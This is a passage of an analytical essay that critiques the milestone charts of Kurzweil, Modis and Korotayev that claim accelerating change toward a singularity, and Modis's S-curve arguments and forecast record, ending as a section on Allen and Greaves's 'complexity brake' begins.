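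Under simple exponential acceleration, the gaps between milestones would halve in a fixed number of years. Kurzweil holds that the pace of fundamental change now doubles every decade. If it had always done so, a gap of 50 years around 1900 would imply a gap of about 50,000 years around 1800. The charts show nothing like that, yet the 2005 book describes order and complexity in them as "growing exponentially".

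Kurzweil expected critics to say that he had picked events to fit a straight line. He replied that the line does not depend on his selection, and he plotted fifteen lists together, including ones from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar". The list-makers use different criteria and date the same events differently, so the points form a thicker line, but the trend is still visible. Another chart replaces these points with 28 "canonical milestones".

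### From 302 events to 28 milestones

Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecasting consultant who rejects the singularity, compiled the canonical milestones. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) describes how he collected 302 events from fifteen lists, sorted them into time buckets that widen with distance from the present, and looked for clusters. Each cluster became a milestone, dated to the average of its events. The earliest is the big bang, and the latest, dated 1995, combines the internet with the sequencing of the human genome.

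Modis acknowledges this dataset's weaknesses. By his count, only twelve of the fifteen lists were independent. One came without dates, which he added himself, and another consisted of his own guesses; the other lists heavily influenced both. Some material came from weak sources, such as an assignment a biology professor had posted online for his class. Only Sagan's calendar gave dates for the whole span from the big bang to the twentieth century. Most of the others came from specialists who covered the periods they knew, so eras are weighted unevenly.

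To turn dates into a quantity, Modis defines the importance of a milestone as the change it introduces multiplied by the time until the next one. He then assumes that all the milestones are about equally important. If *I* is this common importance and *Δt* is the gap to the next milestone, the change *ΔC* is

*ΔC = I/Δt*.

For example, the cluster around the steam engine and the political revolutions has an average date of 1777, modern physics is dated 1900, and DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy are dated 1950. The gaps are 123 and 50 years, so modern physics counts for about two and a half times as much change as the industrial revolution. The formula includes no separate measurement of change. Change is calculated as the reciprocal of the gap, on the assumption that all milestones are equally important. If recent milestones were instead less important in proportion to the shorter gaps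 that follow them, change per milestone would have been constant since the big bang.

The widening buckets are a problem that Modis doesn't list. Milestone 6, with an average date of 430 million years ago, combines the Cambrian explosion with the first land plants, trees, insects, amphibians and reptiles, which palaeontologists date across some 200 million years. Nearer the present, World War II and the internet remain separate milestones. Because the buckets shrink steadily towards the year 2000, the clusters they produce tend to crowd together towards that date. The method therefore pushes the milestones towards a straight line on the countdown chart, whether or not the events accelerate in that way.

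### Two forecasts

Modis plotted the change per milestone against the milestone's number, from 1 to 28, instead of its date. The points rise almost exponentially, but the word "exponential" is misleading here because each step along the horizontal axis is a milestone, and each milestone takes less time than the one before.

Suppose that one gap lasts *g* years and every later gap is a fixed fraction *q* of the one before it. The gaps then add up to

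*g + gq + gq² + … = g/(1 − q)*.

This sum is finite even though it has infinitely many terms. If each gap is half as long as the last, all future milestones fit into twice the length of the current gap. More generally, the time left at any milestone is always the same multiple of the gap that is just starting. If *t\** is the date at which the milestones run together, the pace in milestones per year is

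*pace = C/(t\* − t)*, with *C = 1/(1 − q)*.

The pace doubles whenever the remaining time halves, and it becomes infinite at *t\**. Exponential growth per milestone is thus hyperbolic growth per year.

In Modis's exponential fit, each milestone brings 2.1 times as much change as the one before it. The gap after 1995 should have lasted 14 years, and the next four about 6.6, 3.2, 1.5 and 0.7 years. These gaps and all the shorter ones after them add up to about 27 years. By 2022, according to Modis, a new milestone would arrive every six days, and change would become infinite less than a year later.

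He also fitted a logistic life cycle, which is the growth rate of an S-curve. It rises almost exponentially, peaks and falls away symmetrically. His reasons for expecting S-curves in general are a separate matter, but for the milestones the two fits give these dates:

| Milestone | Exponential fit | Logistic fit |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2009 | 2033 |
| 30 | 2015 | 2078 |
| 31 | 2018 | 2146 |
| 32 | 2020 | 2270 |
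| 33 | 2021 | 2515 |

The past data hardly distinguish the logistic curve from the exponential. Modis finds that the logistic fits a little better and that the last point favours it, but he calls these "weak arguments". Extrapolated backwards, the exponential fit implies a gap of about 30 years after 1950, while the list has a gap of 45. The case for a bend in the curve rests largely on that one gap. Modis gives more weight to the forecasts, and by 2012 no obvious candidate had appeared for the milestone forecast for 2009.

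The exponential forecast clearly failed. It predicted infinite change within a few years, whereas Kurzweil had said in 2001 that growth rates would stay finite. The missing milestones are therefore evidence against extending the countdown chart to its end, and against using it to predict the future. They don't test whether the pace of change doubles every decade or whether computing grows double-exponentially. The forecast was also only a rough test of the hyperbolic curve, since Modis himself wrote that the uncertainty in the date "could easily be more than 20 years".

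### Korotayev's hyperbola

Andrey Korotayev, who studies long-run history at HSE University in Moscow, fitted the hyperbolic curve directly. Korotayev (2024), in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, took one year and divided it by the gap to the next milestone, which gives the number of milestones per year. He then looked for the end date that made the data fit best. For the milestones of Modis and Kurzweil the result is

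*pace = 2.054/(2029 − t)*.

He initially fitted an exponent on the denominator too, but dropped it because it came out at 1.003, very close to 1. The fit has an *R²* of 0.9989, where 1 is perfect. In this formula, the gap after each milestone is always a little under half the time left before 2029.

Korotayev finds it surprising that Kurzweil apparently did not recognise the curve as hyperbolic. He partly blames the vertical axis, which plots the time to the next event instead of the pace and so makes the shape harder to see. By the formula, the pace in 2001, with 28 years left before 2029, would have been doubling in 14 years. That is fairly close to Kurzweil's fixed doubling time of ten years, but on the hyperbola the doubling time keeps shrinking.

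An *R²* so close to 1 is less impressive than it looks, because the dates span billions of years and an error of a factor of two in one of them barely shows on a logarithmic scale. The list puts the big bang 15.5 billion years ago, nearly two billion years earlier than the usual figure, and the fit is still close. Almost any list of events whose ages roughly halve from one to the next would give an *R²* nearly as high. The end date depends mostly on the last few milestones, because a few decades are negligible compared with the gap between the first mammals and the first flowering plants.

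Korotayev's better argument is that a second list gives almost the same result. Alexander Panov, a physicist in Moscow, compiled his own series of turning points from different sources, without knowing of Modis's, and the best fit for it ends in 2027 with an *R²* of 0.9991. Korotayev had been sceptical of both men's choice and dating of milestones, and took their calculations seriously only after he found this agreement. He also reports that the two lists correlate very weakly for much of the period before modern humans. The similar results could mean that a robust law holds regardless of which events are chosen, but they could equally mean that people who summarise world history tend to choose more turning points closer to the present.

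Korotayev's fit supports the claim that the charts are hyperbolic, but he doesn't expect the curve to continue to its end. A 1960 paper by Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted world population to a hyperbola that becomes infinite on 13 November 2026. Population followed the curve until the early 1970s, then fell below it. In *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History* (2023), the slides of an earlier talk, Korotayev concludes that the pace of global evolution has begun to slow in the same way. He interprets the singularity date as a sign of an inflection point, after which change slows in the long run.

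### A new list with AI on it

Modis (2024) declared the logistic forecast sound in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, an update first published in a journal in 2022. The exponential fit had predicted five milestones by then, but Modis found none comparable to the internet, DNA or nuclear energy. He kept 2033 and 2078 as the dates for the next two. For 2033 he suggested a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering, perhaps with a human mission to Mars, and for 2078 he suggested teleportation or the creation of life.

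A quarter of a century without a milestone is evidence against the exponential fit, but it is much weaker evidence for the logistic one. The gap is also consistent with a constant pace of one milestone every forty or fifty years, or with an acceleration somewhat slower than the exponential fit predicts.

About a year later, in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) counted the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone comparable to the internet and the printing press. This time he started with the domestication of fire and distilled 14 milestones from 128 events. The sources include Sagan's calendar, a list from the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer, a list that Modis wrote with a colleague, and 25 events that ChatGPT supplied and Modis checked and edited. He also emailed more than a hundred Nobel laureates. Two of them and two other scientists each suggested one or two additions.

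The new list dates some early milestones very differently. Fire moves from 325,000 years ago to 700,000, which puts it before *Homo sapiens* instead of after, and agriculture moves from about 19,000 years ago to about 10,000. These changes hardly alter the fitted curve because, as Modis himself notes, milestones before the Renaissance have such small values that they barely affect it. Only the later milestones matter to the fit, and the value for AI is still unknown because its successor hasn't arrived, which leaves five informative points for a curve with three adjustable parameters.

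On this new list, the next milestone should come between 2050 and 2052 and add less complexity than AI. Modis says that AI came "ten years earlier" than forecast and treats the new results as largely compatible with the old. But ten years is about a quarter of the 38-year gap that the logistic fit had predicted between the internet and the next milestone. The exponential fit had predicted 14 years. If AI in 2023 is the right milestone, the actual gap was 28 years, somewhat closer to the logistic prediction.

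The new dates also weaken the evidence for a peak. The last four gaps on the 2025 list are 127, 55, 44 and 28 years. The gaps have shrunk less steeply since the middle of the twentieth century, as expected near the midpoint of an S-curve. But every gap on the list is still shorter than the one before it, so the declining half of the curve is entirely extrapolation.

Modis's peak has moved, too. It was in the mid-1990s in the 2012 fit, but in the 2025 fit it is three-quarters of the way from the internet to AI, or around 2016. He chose a new set of events after AI had arrived and fitted the curve again. This is a reasonable way to update a model, but it can't confirm the earlier version. If he had kept the old list and waited until 2033, he could have tested the original forecast.

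The next milestone may not settle the matter either. If the gaps between milestones kept shrinking at their average rate since the industrial revolution, it would come around 2040. That is only ten to twelve years before Modis's date, and he accepted an error of about that size for AI. People would also still have to agree on which event to count.

In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) repeats the analysis with the most prominent of these events and again expects the next cluster around 2050, but his claims are more cautious. He calls the method a heuristic indicator of complexity rather than a precise measure, and the assumption that the events are equally important a defensible simplification. He writes that whether the acceleration will continue, level off or reverse "remains an open question".

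### Remembering the recent past

The most damaging objection to all these lists is that people know more about recent events than distant ones, so they divide the recent past more finely. Someone making such a list in any century would then find milestones getting closer together as they approached their own time.

Modis raised this objection against his own data in an afterthought to the 2012 chapter. Someone had told him that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the internet. He asked whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, and whether anyone will remember Facebook in a thousand years. If importance fades with time, he wrote, that alone "would suffice to explain the exponential pattern of our milestones", and there might be no large-scale acceleration.

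The layout of the countdown chart makes this worry more serious. An event from 50 years ago can't have been followed by a gap of a thousand years, because the next event on the list has already happened. No point can therefore appear above the line where the gap equals the event's age. Ancient events that followed each other quickly, such as two upheavals a million years apart in the age of the dinosaurs, would fall well below that line. The chart looks straight partly because the lists contain so few of these events. Records of the distant past are the poorest, and list-makers are least interested in its details.

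The biologist PZ Myers objected to the choice of events for a related reason. Kurzweil's biological milestones include the arrival of mammals, primates and humans, which are branchings in the ancestry of our own species. Myers pointed out that the ancestry of cows has similar branchings, so a chart of cow milestones would look much the same for the first few billion years. Combining fifteen lists does not help much, since people wrote all of them and people care most about the branch that led to humans. The objection applies less to the last few thousand years, where every milestone is a human achievement.

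Critics also attacked the way the chart ends. In Washington Monthly's *the singularity* (2005), the journalist Kevin Drum complained that Kurzweil's line stopped about thirty years before the present. When he extended the line to the previous month, it implied that inventions on the scale of agriculture or the computer should now be arriving about a week apart.

The writer Kevin Kelly took up Drum's version in 2006, in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*. He argued that any such chart puts the singularity at the moment when someone draws the chart. In his example, if Benjamin Franklin had plotted the same graph in 1800, it would have put the singularity in that year. Kelly concluded that the singularity is an illusion that moves along with the observer, so it always seems near.

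Modis's canonical dates allow a check. If each gap is half as long as the last, the time remaining after a milestone equals the gap that has just ended. The end date is then the date of the latest milestone plus the gap before it:

| Latest milestone | Date | Gap before it | Implied end date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero and decimals, fall of Rome | 560 | 997 years | 1557 |
| Printing press, scientific method | 1461 | 901 years | 2362 |
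| Steam engine, political revolutions | 1777 | 316 years | 2093 |
| Modern physics | 1900 | 123 years | 2023 |
| DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | 1950 | 50 years | 2000 |
| Internet, human genome | 1995 | 45 years | 2040 |

With this list, Franklin would have expected the singularity in 2093, not in 1800. The end date of a true hyperbola does not depend on when the observer lives, so Kelly's argument is mathematically too strong. Kelly also calls the growth exponential, but a simple exponential would not give a straight line on this chart.

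He may still be right about the illusion, because Franklin would not have had this list. Modis counted the age of every event back from 2000 and grouped the ages into intervals that get shorter towards 2000. If successive ages counted this way roughly halve, the list will always point to a date near 2000. Someone who compiled a list by the same method in 1800 would probably have included many eighteenth-century events that are now forgotten, and so got a date near 1800.

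Kurzweil (2006) replied to Kelly within months in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*. He wrote that infinity is irrelevant because his metaphor is the event horizon of a black hole, where densities are finite but an outsider can hardly see further in. He accepted that an exponential looks the same everywhere, but argued that it has very different effects at different levels. When the early internet doubled from 10,000 computers to 20,000, he wrote, only a few thousand scientists cared, but doubling from 10 million to 20 million transformed society.

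Kurzweil called Drum's extension of the chart "utterly invalid" because one cannot extend a straight line when the time axis is logarithmic. He said the charts were meant to show only that there has been acceleration. In his view, a trend can be extended when time is on a linear axis and only the other quantity is logarithmic, but only if new paradigms are available to sustain it. He referred Kelly to a chart of that type elsewhere in the book.

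This answer rebuts the charge that Kurzweil predicted Drum's weekly inventions. But it also means that the chart, titled "Countdown to Singularity", contains no information about when, or whether, a singularity will come. And the part of the line that Kurzweil did plot is still hyperbolic, even if it isn't extended.

Kurzweil's rule for extending trends is sound, but applying it to the milestones gives his claim little support. On Modis's 2025 dates, the gap to the next milestone fell from 127 years at the industrial revolution to 28 years at the internet, 226 years later. The pace therefore doubled about once a century, whereas Kurzweil asserts that it doubles every decade. He could reply that he counts smaller changes than Modis does, but he would then need a different list of milestones to support his claim.

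Kurzweil's response to Kelly doesn't address memory. He comes closest to an answer in his 2005 book, where he appeals to common sense, arguing that a billion years ago not much happened in a million years, whereas the World Wide Web went from invention to mass use in about a decade. The contrast is surely real in some sense, since no organism was building communication networks a billion years ago. It is harder to say how much of the smooth line between the two periods is real.

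Modis offered a fuller defence in 2025, when he reprinted his afterthought and granted that there is some truth in it, but argued that the most important events survive the passage of time. His forecasts depend mainly on the milestones since the Renaissance, and he thinks it unlikely that historians have forgotten such a major turning point from the past five centuries. That is plausible for the printing press and the steam engine. The most recent entries on his new list, such as milestone 14, "Artificial Intelligence, big data, social media", are less secure because nobody yet knows what will last.

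## Modis's argument that all growth follows S-curves

Modis argues that nothing in nature keeps growing exponentially, so any exponential trend is the early part of an S-curve. His logistic fit to the milestones is one application of this claim. If he is right, the growth in computing power that Kurzweil graphs will also level off. Modis thinks the ceiling can't be far above the level already reached.

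Modis first made the case in *The Singularity Myth* (2006), a review of Kurzweil's 2005 book. He accused Kurzweil of extrapolating mathematical functions instead of natural laws. His 2012 chapter, the source of the milestone forecasts, contains a longer version with more data.

### The logistic law and the deviation table

The natural law that Modis has in mind makes growth proportional to two things at once, the amount already achieved and the amount still to come. In symbols,

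*x′ = (r/K)·x·(K − x)*,

which is the logistic equation with its terms rearranged. Rabbits in a fenced field multiply slowly at first because there are few parents, and slowly at the end because there is little grass left.

To find out when a logistic curve visibly departs from exponential growth, Modis compares it with the exponential that it approaches as one goes back in time. Let *t₀* be the date at which the logistic reaches half its ceiling, and write *u* for *e^(r(t − t₀))*. The logistic curve is then *K·u/(1 + u)* and the exponential is *K·u*, so the exponential is higher by a factor of 1 + *u*. If *p* is the fraction of the ceiling that the logistic has reached, then *p = u/(1 + u)*, which gives

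*excess of the exponential over the logistic = u = p/(1 − p)*.

The rise still to come is 1/*p*. Modis lists the excess for values of *p* from 10% to 50%, and the excess for smaller values can be calculated with the same formula.

| Share of ceiling reached | Exponential is higher by | Ceiling, as a multiple of the present level |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 100 |
| 3% | 3% | 33 |
| 7% | 8% | 14 |
| 10% | 11% | 10 |
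| 13% | 15% | 7.7 |
| 20% | 25% | 5 |
| 50% | 100% | 2 |

In 2012 Modis described the gap between the exponential and the logistic as a fraction of the final ceiling, but his numbers are fractions of the logistic's current height. When the logistic reaches 13% of its ceiling, the gap is 15% of the logistic's current height but only about 2% of the ceiling, so the gap is small on a graph that shows the whole S-curve.

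Modis wrote that most readers would accept a deviation of 15% as significant. A curve that has bent by that much has reached 13% of its ceiling and can grow only about sevenfold more. Modis printed the same table a year later in *Long-term GDP forecasts and the prospects for growth* (2013), but wrote that most readers would accept 25%, which reduces the remaining growth to fivefold. The arithmetic is correct in both versions, but the choice of threshold is subjective.

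### Where the "knee" falls

Kurzweil says that technology is now at the knee of its exponential curve. Modis correctly points out that an exponential has no knee, and he redefines the term as the moment when a process that still looks exponential begins to have a very serious impact on society. This must happen before the curve visibly departs from an exponential, so he puts the knee at 13% of the S-curve's ceiling or lower.

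Modis also argues that the knee can't come much before 10% of final growth, because of infant mortality. A tree seedling less than a tenth of its final height can still be eaten by a rabbit or trodden on, and by analogy a process that has completed less than a tenth of its growth can't matter much to society. In *There Will Be No Singularity*, a short piece that slightly predates the chapter, he combined the two limits and concluded that any trend approaching a knee today can grow by a further factor of 7 to 10.

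Modis supports the range with three historical cases, which he analyzed in both 2006 and 2012:

| Case | Knee as share of ceiling, 2006 | Knee as share of ceiling, 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| World population | 28% or 8% | 8% |
| Cumulative US oil production | 10% | 7% |
| Transistors per Intel processor | about 3% | 12.5% |

The population figures for 2006 depend on whether the population explosion began around 1950 or three centuries earlier. Modis moved the oil knee to the early 1930s, when cars had replaced almost all horses in personal transport, and he changed his estimate of the ceiling for transistors. The range narrowed from 3–28% to 7–13% over six years, mostly because he chose different points on the same curves. The transistor case is also circular, because nobody had observed the ceiling and Modis had to assume one to say how close the knee was to it.

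The larger difficulty is that the upper limit on the knee doesn't limit future growth. If a curve has not yet deviated from an exponential by 15%, it has reached less than 13% of its ceiling, so it will grow at least 7.7-fold, and it may grow a millionfold. Modis himself writes that at least a sevenfold increase remains. Only the seedling argument gives a maximum. Foresters know how tall an oak will get because they have seen other oaks, but there has been only one history of computing. A technology's effect on society also depends on what it can do, not on how close it is to its ceiling.

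One of Modis's own examples contradicts the seedling rule. When he fits an S-curve to world population over the last two thousand years, instead of the twentieth century alone, he gets a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people around 2700. He writes that the curve was 23% complete, but the six billion people alive in 2000 were about a third of one percent of that ceiling. He admits the date is far-fetched but defends the ceiling as possible, citing a calculation by the physicist Cesare Marchetti that the Earth could support about a trillion people. If that ceiling were real, humanity would have cleared forests and changed the climate long before it reached 1% of its final size.

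### How much early data reveal about a ceiling

Modis knows how uncertain such ceilings are. For the two-thousand-year population curve, he quotes an error of up to 75% either way at 90% confidence, a range of about 440 billion to 3.1 trillion people. That range covers only statistical error and assumes that the curve is logistic. The fit to twentieth-century population alone gives a ceiling of nine billion, nearly 200 times lower than the ceiling from the longer curve, although both curves fit their data well.

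Errors in S-curve fits shrink once the curve is well advanced. *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, a 1994 study that Modis wrote with Alain Debecker, tested about 35,000 fits on simulated data. If the data cover at least half of the S-curve, and each point is accurate to within 10%, the estimated ceiling is usually right to within 20%. This rule is useful for a product whose sales have passed their peak, but not for a trend that still looks exponential.

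Modis and his critics could agree on this last point. In his 2013 paper he fitted logistic curves to output per person in China and India, and wrote that it is "not realistic" to estimate uncertainties for their ceilings, because the patterns are still exponential for all practical purposes. He instead used a lower limit from the deviation table and an upper limit from infant mortality, which put the ceilings at 5 to 10 times the current level. In the abstract of a preprint version, he had put them at 7 to 15 times.

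Computing is in the same position as China and India were in that paper. Suppose one forecaster expects price-performance to level off at 100 times today's value and another at 10,000 times. The curve should now be 1% below the pure exponential in the first case and 0.01% below it in the second. Nordhaus found that estimates for a single early machine could differ by a factor of three, so no one could tell from a series of computer data which forecaster is right. The two ceilings are less than seven doublings apart, or about eleven years at the recent pace of AI chips, so growth would slow with little warning.

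The software that fits the curves also introduces bias. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, estimates that he has made between 15,000 and 20,000 logistic fits and reports that all fitting programs tend to put the ceiling too low and too early. To compensate, he runs several fits and keeps the one with the highest ceiling. Even so, he acknowledges that his forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low after ten years, and that later data contradicted some excellent fits. His articles on method are much more cautious than the title *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*.

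### One S-curve cannot accelerate

A logistic curve's percentage growth rate is *r(1 − x/K)*. This rate falls from the start, though imperceptibly at first, so the doubling time keeps getting longer. A single S-curve therefore conflicts with Kurzweil's double exponential at every date, not just near the ceiling. It also conflicts with the twentieth-century record, since Nagy and colleagues found that doubling times had shrunk in all six of their measures of information technology.

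Modis offered an explanation for the shrinking in 2006. He argued that Kurzweil gets double exponentials only when he divides performance by price, which means dividing a rising logistic curve by a falling one. Suppose that performance is far below its ceiling and grows at a rate *a*, while cost falls along a downward S-curve of steepness *b*. If *q* is the fraction of the fall that is complete, performance per dollar grows at the rate *a + b·q*. This rate rises from *a* to *a + b* and then levels off. On a graph, this would look like acceleration for a few decades, even without a law of accelerating returns.

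The explanation fits the two-piece pattern in the computing data fairly well, with faster growth after a break and constant doubling times on either side. But three of the six series that Nagy and colleagues tested also accelerated, even though they are not divided by price. Their acceleration must have had another cause, such as rising investment or a series of new paradigms.

### Kurzweil's reply

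Kurzweil's annoyed reply appears directly after Modis's chapter. He wrote that his book makes the same point about S-curves as Modis, in almost the same language, and quoted from five of its sections in support. Modis had admitted in 2006 that he stopped reading the book around page 150, though he knew that Kurzweil accepted limits and placed them after the singularity.

Kurzweil rejected nearly all of Modis's evidence because the law of accelerating returns concerns growth across successive paradigms, not the S-curve of any single one. He argued that output, population, car accidents and AIDS are not information technologies. He also argued that the number of internet users has to saturate because the number of people is finite, that the proper measure of communication is bits, or bits per dollar, and that transistors per chip describe only part of one paradigm.

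Some of this is fair, since deaths from car accidents have no bearing on whether computers keep improving. But Kurzweil's earlier claims justify a wider test. In 2001 he wrote that the law applies to "all of technology, indeed to any true evolutionary process", and he charted the number of internet hosts as an example. Modis's graph of American output directly parallels one in Kurzweil's 2005 book. In 2012 Kurzweil defended a narrower law, limited to the price-performance and capacity of information technologies.

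In his 2007 article, Modis says a forecaster may use an S-curve only when something multiplies and has a finite niche to fill. For rabbits the niche is the field, and for oil it is the amount in the ground. Kurzweil raised the example of rabbits himself in 2001 and argued that an evolutionary process is different because its resources are relatively unbounded. These resources are the growing order of the process, which supplies better tools at every stage, and the variety of the environment, including changing markets, which keeps offering new options. Kurzweil's argument is more of an analogy than a measurement, but Modis doesn't identify a niche for computing power.

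Modis suggests that people will stop wanting more of it, just as they no longer ask for thinner pocket calculators. That could well happen, but he gives no evidence that demand is weakening.

Kurzweil does accept one limit, set by the matter and energy needed to compute, store or send a bit. By his estimate, computing in 2012 could still improve trillions of times before reaching that limit, and it had already improved trillions of times since it began. A trillionfold improvement takes about 40 doublings. Starting from 2012, at the recent AI chip pace of 1.7 years per doubling, that would take until about 2080.

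This calculation shows only that physics does not forbid the growth. Engineers might run out of affordable methods long before they reach a physical limit, which would make the real ceiling much lower. Kurzweil also argues that progress does not depend on hardware alone. He cites a planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. Even if hardware reached a ceiling, the whole system could keep getting more powerful for a time.

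### S-curves inside a larger S-curve

Modis had answered the argument from successive paradigms well before Kurzweil's reply. Since *Fractal aspects of natural growth* (1994), he has argued that S-curves are nested. A series of small S-curves, each starting where the last ends, forms a larger one that also levels off. His examples include the stable chemical elements, discovered in four waves over three centuries, and the Italian railways, built in three waves.

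He also worked out that the small curves should have their longest life cycles near the middle of the large curve and shorter ones towards both ends, and that the amount of growth in each should follow the same pattern. When life cycles have shrunk to 41% of the longest one, the large curve has reached 80% of its ceiling, and when they have shrunk to 30%, it has reached 87%. He gives the example of a laborer at a computer maker's loading dock, who can infer that the technology is about 87% exhausted if the names on the boxes change three times as often as before.

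Modis applied this to Microsoft Windows. Windows XP had gone the longest before being replaced, and he expected Vista and Windows 7 to last a little over half as long. He concluded from this that Windows technology was between 69% and 80% exhausted and would reach its end in the late 2020s. Release intervals are a weak basis for such a forecast because a company can release a new version for commercial reasons, whether or not the technology has changed much.

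Kurzweil says that the time between paradigm shifts halves every decade, and he takes this as a sign of acceleration. In Modis's nested model, shortening life cycles are a sign that growth is nearing its end. Since faster paradigm shifts are consistent with both views, their pace can't decide between them. The size of each step could, because each new paradigm near the end adds less than the one before under Modis's model and more under Kurzweil's.

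By this standard, computing is not near its end. Integrated circuits have added far more calculations per dollar than all the earlier paradigms together. They have also lasted much longer. Kurzweil dates transistors to about 1947 and integrated circuits to about 1958, so the transistor paradigm lasted little more than a decade, while integrated circuits have lasted nearly seventy years. This fits poorly with Kurzweil's expectation that the shifts will come faster. Modis's scheme places a long life cycle near the middle of the large curve, but nobody can tell whether it is the longest until later ones turn out shorter.

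Modis argues that growth slows between one S-curve and the next, and in 2007 he put the ideal transition at the point where the old process is about 90% complete and the new one 3%. Kurzweil sees the same pattern in his own charts of communications technology. The pattern is weak in the price of computing, which still fell by 22% a year from 1975 to 1985, the slowest postwar decade in Nordhaus's series.

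Nesting also weakens Modis's own limit. If a new S-curve can begin where an old one ends, the ceiling of the current curve is weak evidence for the ceiling of overall growth. In an extreme example, he presents the population of nine billion from one fit as a possible step toward the 1.75 trillion from the other. To cap growth at 7 to 14 times its present level, he would need to show that today's curve is the last.

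A better test is to plot the percentage growth rate of price-performance against its level. A logistic curve gives a straight line that falls to zero at the ceiling, an exponential gives a flat line, and a double exponential gives a rising one. Epoch AI estimated a doubling time of 1.7 years for AI chips in 2023–2025, with an interval from 1.4 to 2.3 years. The average over the four decades to 2006 was also about 1.7 years. If the doubling time has lengthened from 1.7 years to 2.3, computing has reached about a quarter of its ceiling. If it hasn't lengthened at all, the ceiling could be at any height. Present data are therefore consistent with both Modis's S-curve and a plain exponential.

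### How Modis's forecasts turned out

Modis says that forecasters should ultimately be judged by the quality of their forecasts. One of his early successes was a forecast of AIDS deaths in the United States. He fitted an S-curve to deaths up to 1988, when other forecasts ranged from pessimistic to catastrophic, and projected that AIDS would level off at 2.3% of all deaths in the 1990s. It did so by about 1995 and then declined as drugs improved. He later found that officials had revised some of the figures he had used by up to 80%, so his success may have been partly luck.

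Modis expected transistors per processor to reach a ceiling by the late 2020s, at no more than about eight times the 2012 level. He did not derive this ceiling from the data but constrained the curve to level off by then, relying on a statement by Gordon Moore, the co-founder of Intel, that three more generations of chips were to come. In 2006 Modis had cited five generations and allowed a rise of up to 32 times. If transistor counts doubled every two years, his ceiling doubled between 2006 and 2012. He also notes that Moore lengthened the doubling time from one year in 1965 to two years in 1975. But by Modis's account it then stayed at two years for almost four decades, whereas on an S-curve it would have kept lengthening.

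Performance per dollar, Kurzweil's preferred measure, provides a cleaner check on Modis's general limit. Modis wrote that any trend approaching its knee could grow by only another factor of 7 to 10, or at most 14 based on his historical cases. Performance per dollar rose about 37-fold between Nvidia's P100 chip of 2016 and its GB300 of 2025, so the forecast failed. Modis could reply that the knee had not yet arrived in 2012, but without a date for the knee, his limit cannot be used to make forecasts.

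Modis found that a logistic curve fitted total American output, adjusted for inflation, about three times better than an exponential, with a chi-square (a measure of misfit) of 1,112 against 3,250. He concluded that growth would progressively slow from 2013. The percentage growth rate falls throughout a logistic curve, so "slow" here means that the yearly increase in dollars starts to shrink, which happens at the curve's midpoint. The logistic curve has an extra adjustable parameter, so it should fit somewhat better in any case. Fitting better than a single exponential also doesn't establish an S-curve, because growth might have dropped from one steady rate to another.

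The curve parameters in Modis's 2013 paper imply that output per person, in 2005 dollars, rises from about $45,300 in 2012 to $53,000 in 2025, while annual growth slows from 1.3% to 1.1%. If growth had stayed at its 2012 rate, the 2025 figure would be about 2% higher. That difference is smaller than the 2.9% by which the data typically deviate from the fitted curve, so thirteen years are too few to tell whether the forecast is right.

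Output per person in current dollars, not adjusted for inflation, was forecast to level off at about $63,800, with growth of only 1.1% a year in 2020. Dividing this curve by the inflation-adjusted one gives a forecast for prices, which Modis described as "something of a Holy Grail quest for economists". By this calculation, American prices should have risen about 18% between 2000 and 2025 and started to fall around 2019. Consumer prices actually rose by nearly 90%. If output in current dollars had followed its curve through that much inflation, the average American would have produced about an eighth less in 2025 than in 2000. No such decline occurred, so the forecasts for prices and for output in current dollars both failed, even though the underlying curve had closely fit eighty years of data.

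Whether Modis's internet forecast failed depends on when its ten years began. He wrote in 2012 that the internet rush was over and that use outside the United States and the European Union would grow from 18% of the population to a ceiling of 33% in ten years. Counted from 2012, the forecast was wrong, because by 2022 more than half of the world's people were online and only about a tenth lived in the United States and the European Union. But Modis took the analysis from an article he had published in 2005. If the ten years began then, they ended in 2015, and he could assign the later growth to the next S-curve, which he expected after a lull of about a decade. A ceiling that another S-curve can replace that soon is hard to refute and doesn't limit growth for long.

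### An end to growth, before or after 2045

Kurzweil already accepts that growth will flatten some time after this century, so a proof that every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve would not contradict his forecast for 2045. To contradict it, Modis has to argue that growth will level off before then.

If Kurzweil's estimate of the physical limit is right, the S-curve would bend well after 2045. At a doubling every 1.7 years, price-performance would improve about 700,000-fold between 2012 and 2045, less than a millionth of the trillionfold improvement his estimate allows. The limit is quite possibly lower, but it would have to be lower by many factors of ten before an S-curve differed noticeably from an exponential in 2045.

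Modis's estimates of the final ceiling are too high to imply a noticeable slowdown by 2045. In 2006 he granted, for the sake of argument, that the trend would hold until that year, and applied his limit only from then on. Kurzweil's graph has supercomputers reaching 6 × 10²³ operations per second in 2045. Modis arrived at an ultimate ceiling of about 10²⁵, far below the 10⁵⁰ that Kurzweil foresees in the long run. In 2012 he again wrote that computing would fall short of 10⁵⁰ by at least 25 orders of magnitude, which allows up to 10²⁵. With a ceiling of 10²⁵, supercomputers in 2045 would have reached 6% of it, and according to Modis's own deviation table, a logistic curve at that stage is still within about 6% of the exponential.

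## Allen and Greaves's complexity brake

Allen and Greaves (2011) argued in *The Singularity Isn't Near* that scientific understanding becomes harder to extend the further it goes, and that this "complexity brake" would delay the singularity until long after 2045. They proposed no ceiling, whereas Modis's objection depends on one that he cannot locate. Paul Allen co-founded Microsoft and had founded an institute for brain science in Seattle. Mark Greaves, a computer scientist, worked for him. MIT Technology Review published their essay in October 2011 and Kurzweil's reply about a week later.

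A complexity brake doesn't determine the growth curve by itself, because progress can still be exponential when each step takes more work than the last, as long as the amount of work grows fast enough.

### The argument, premise by premise

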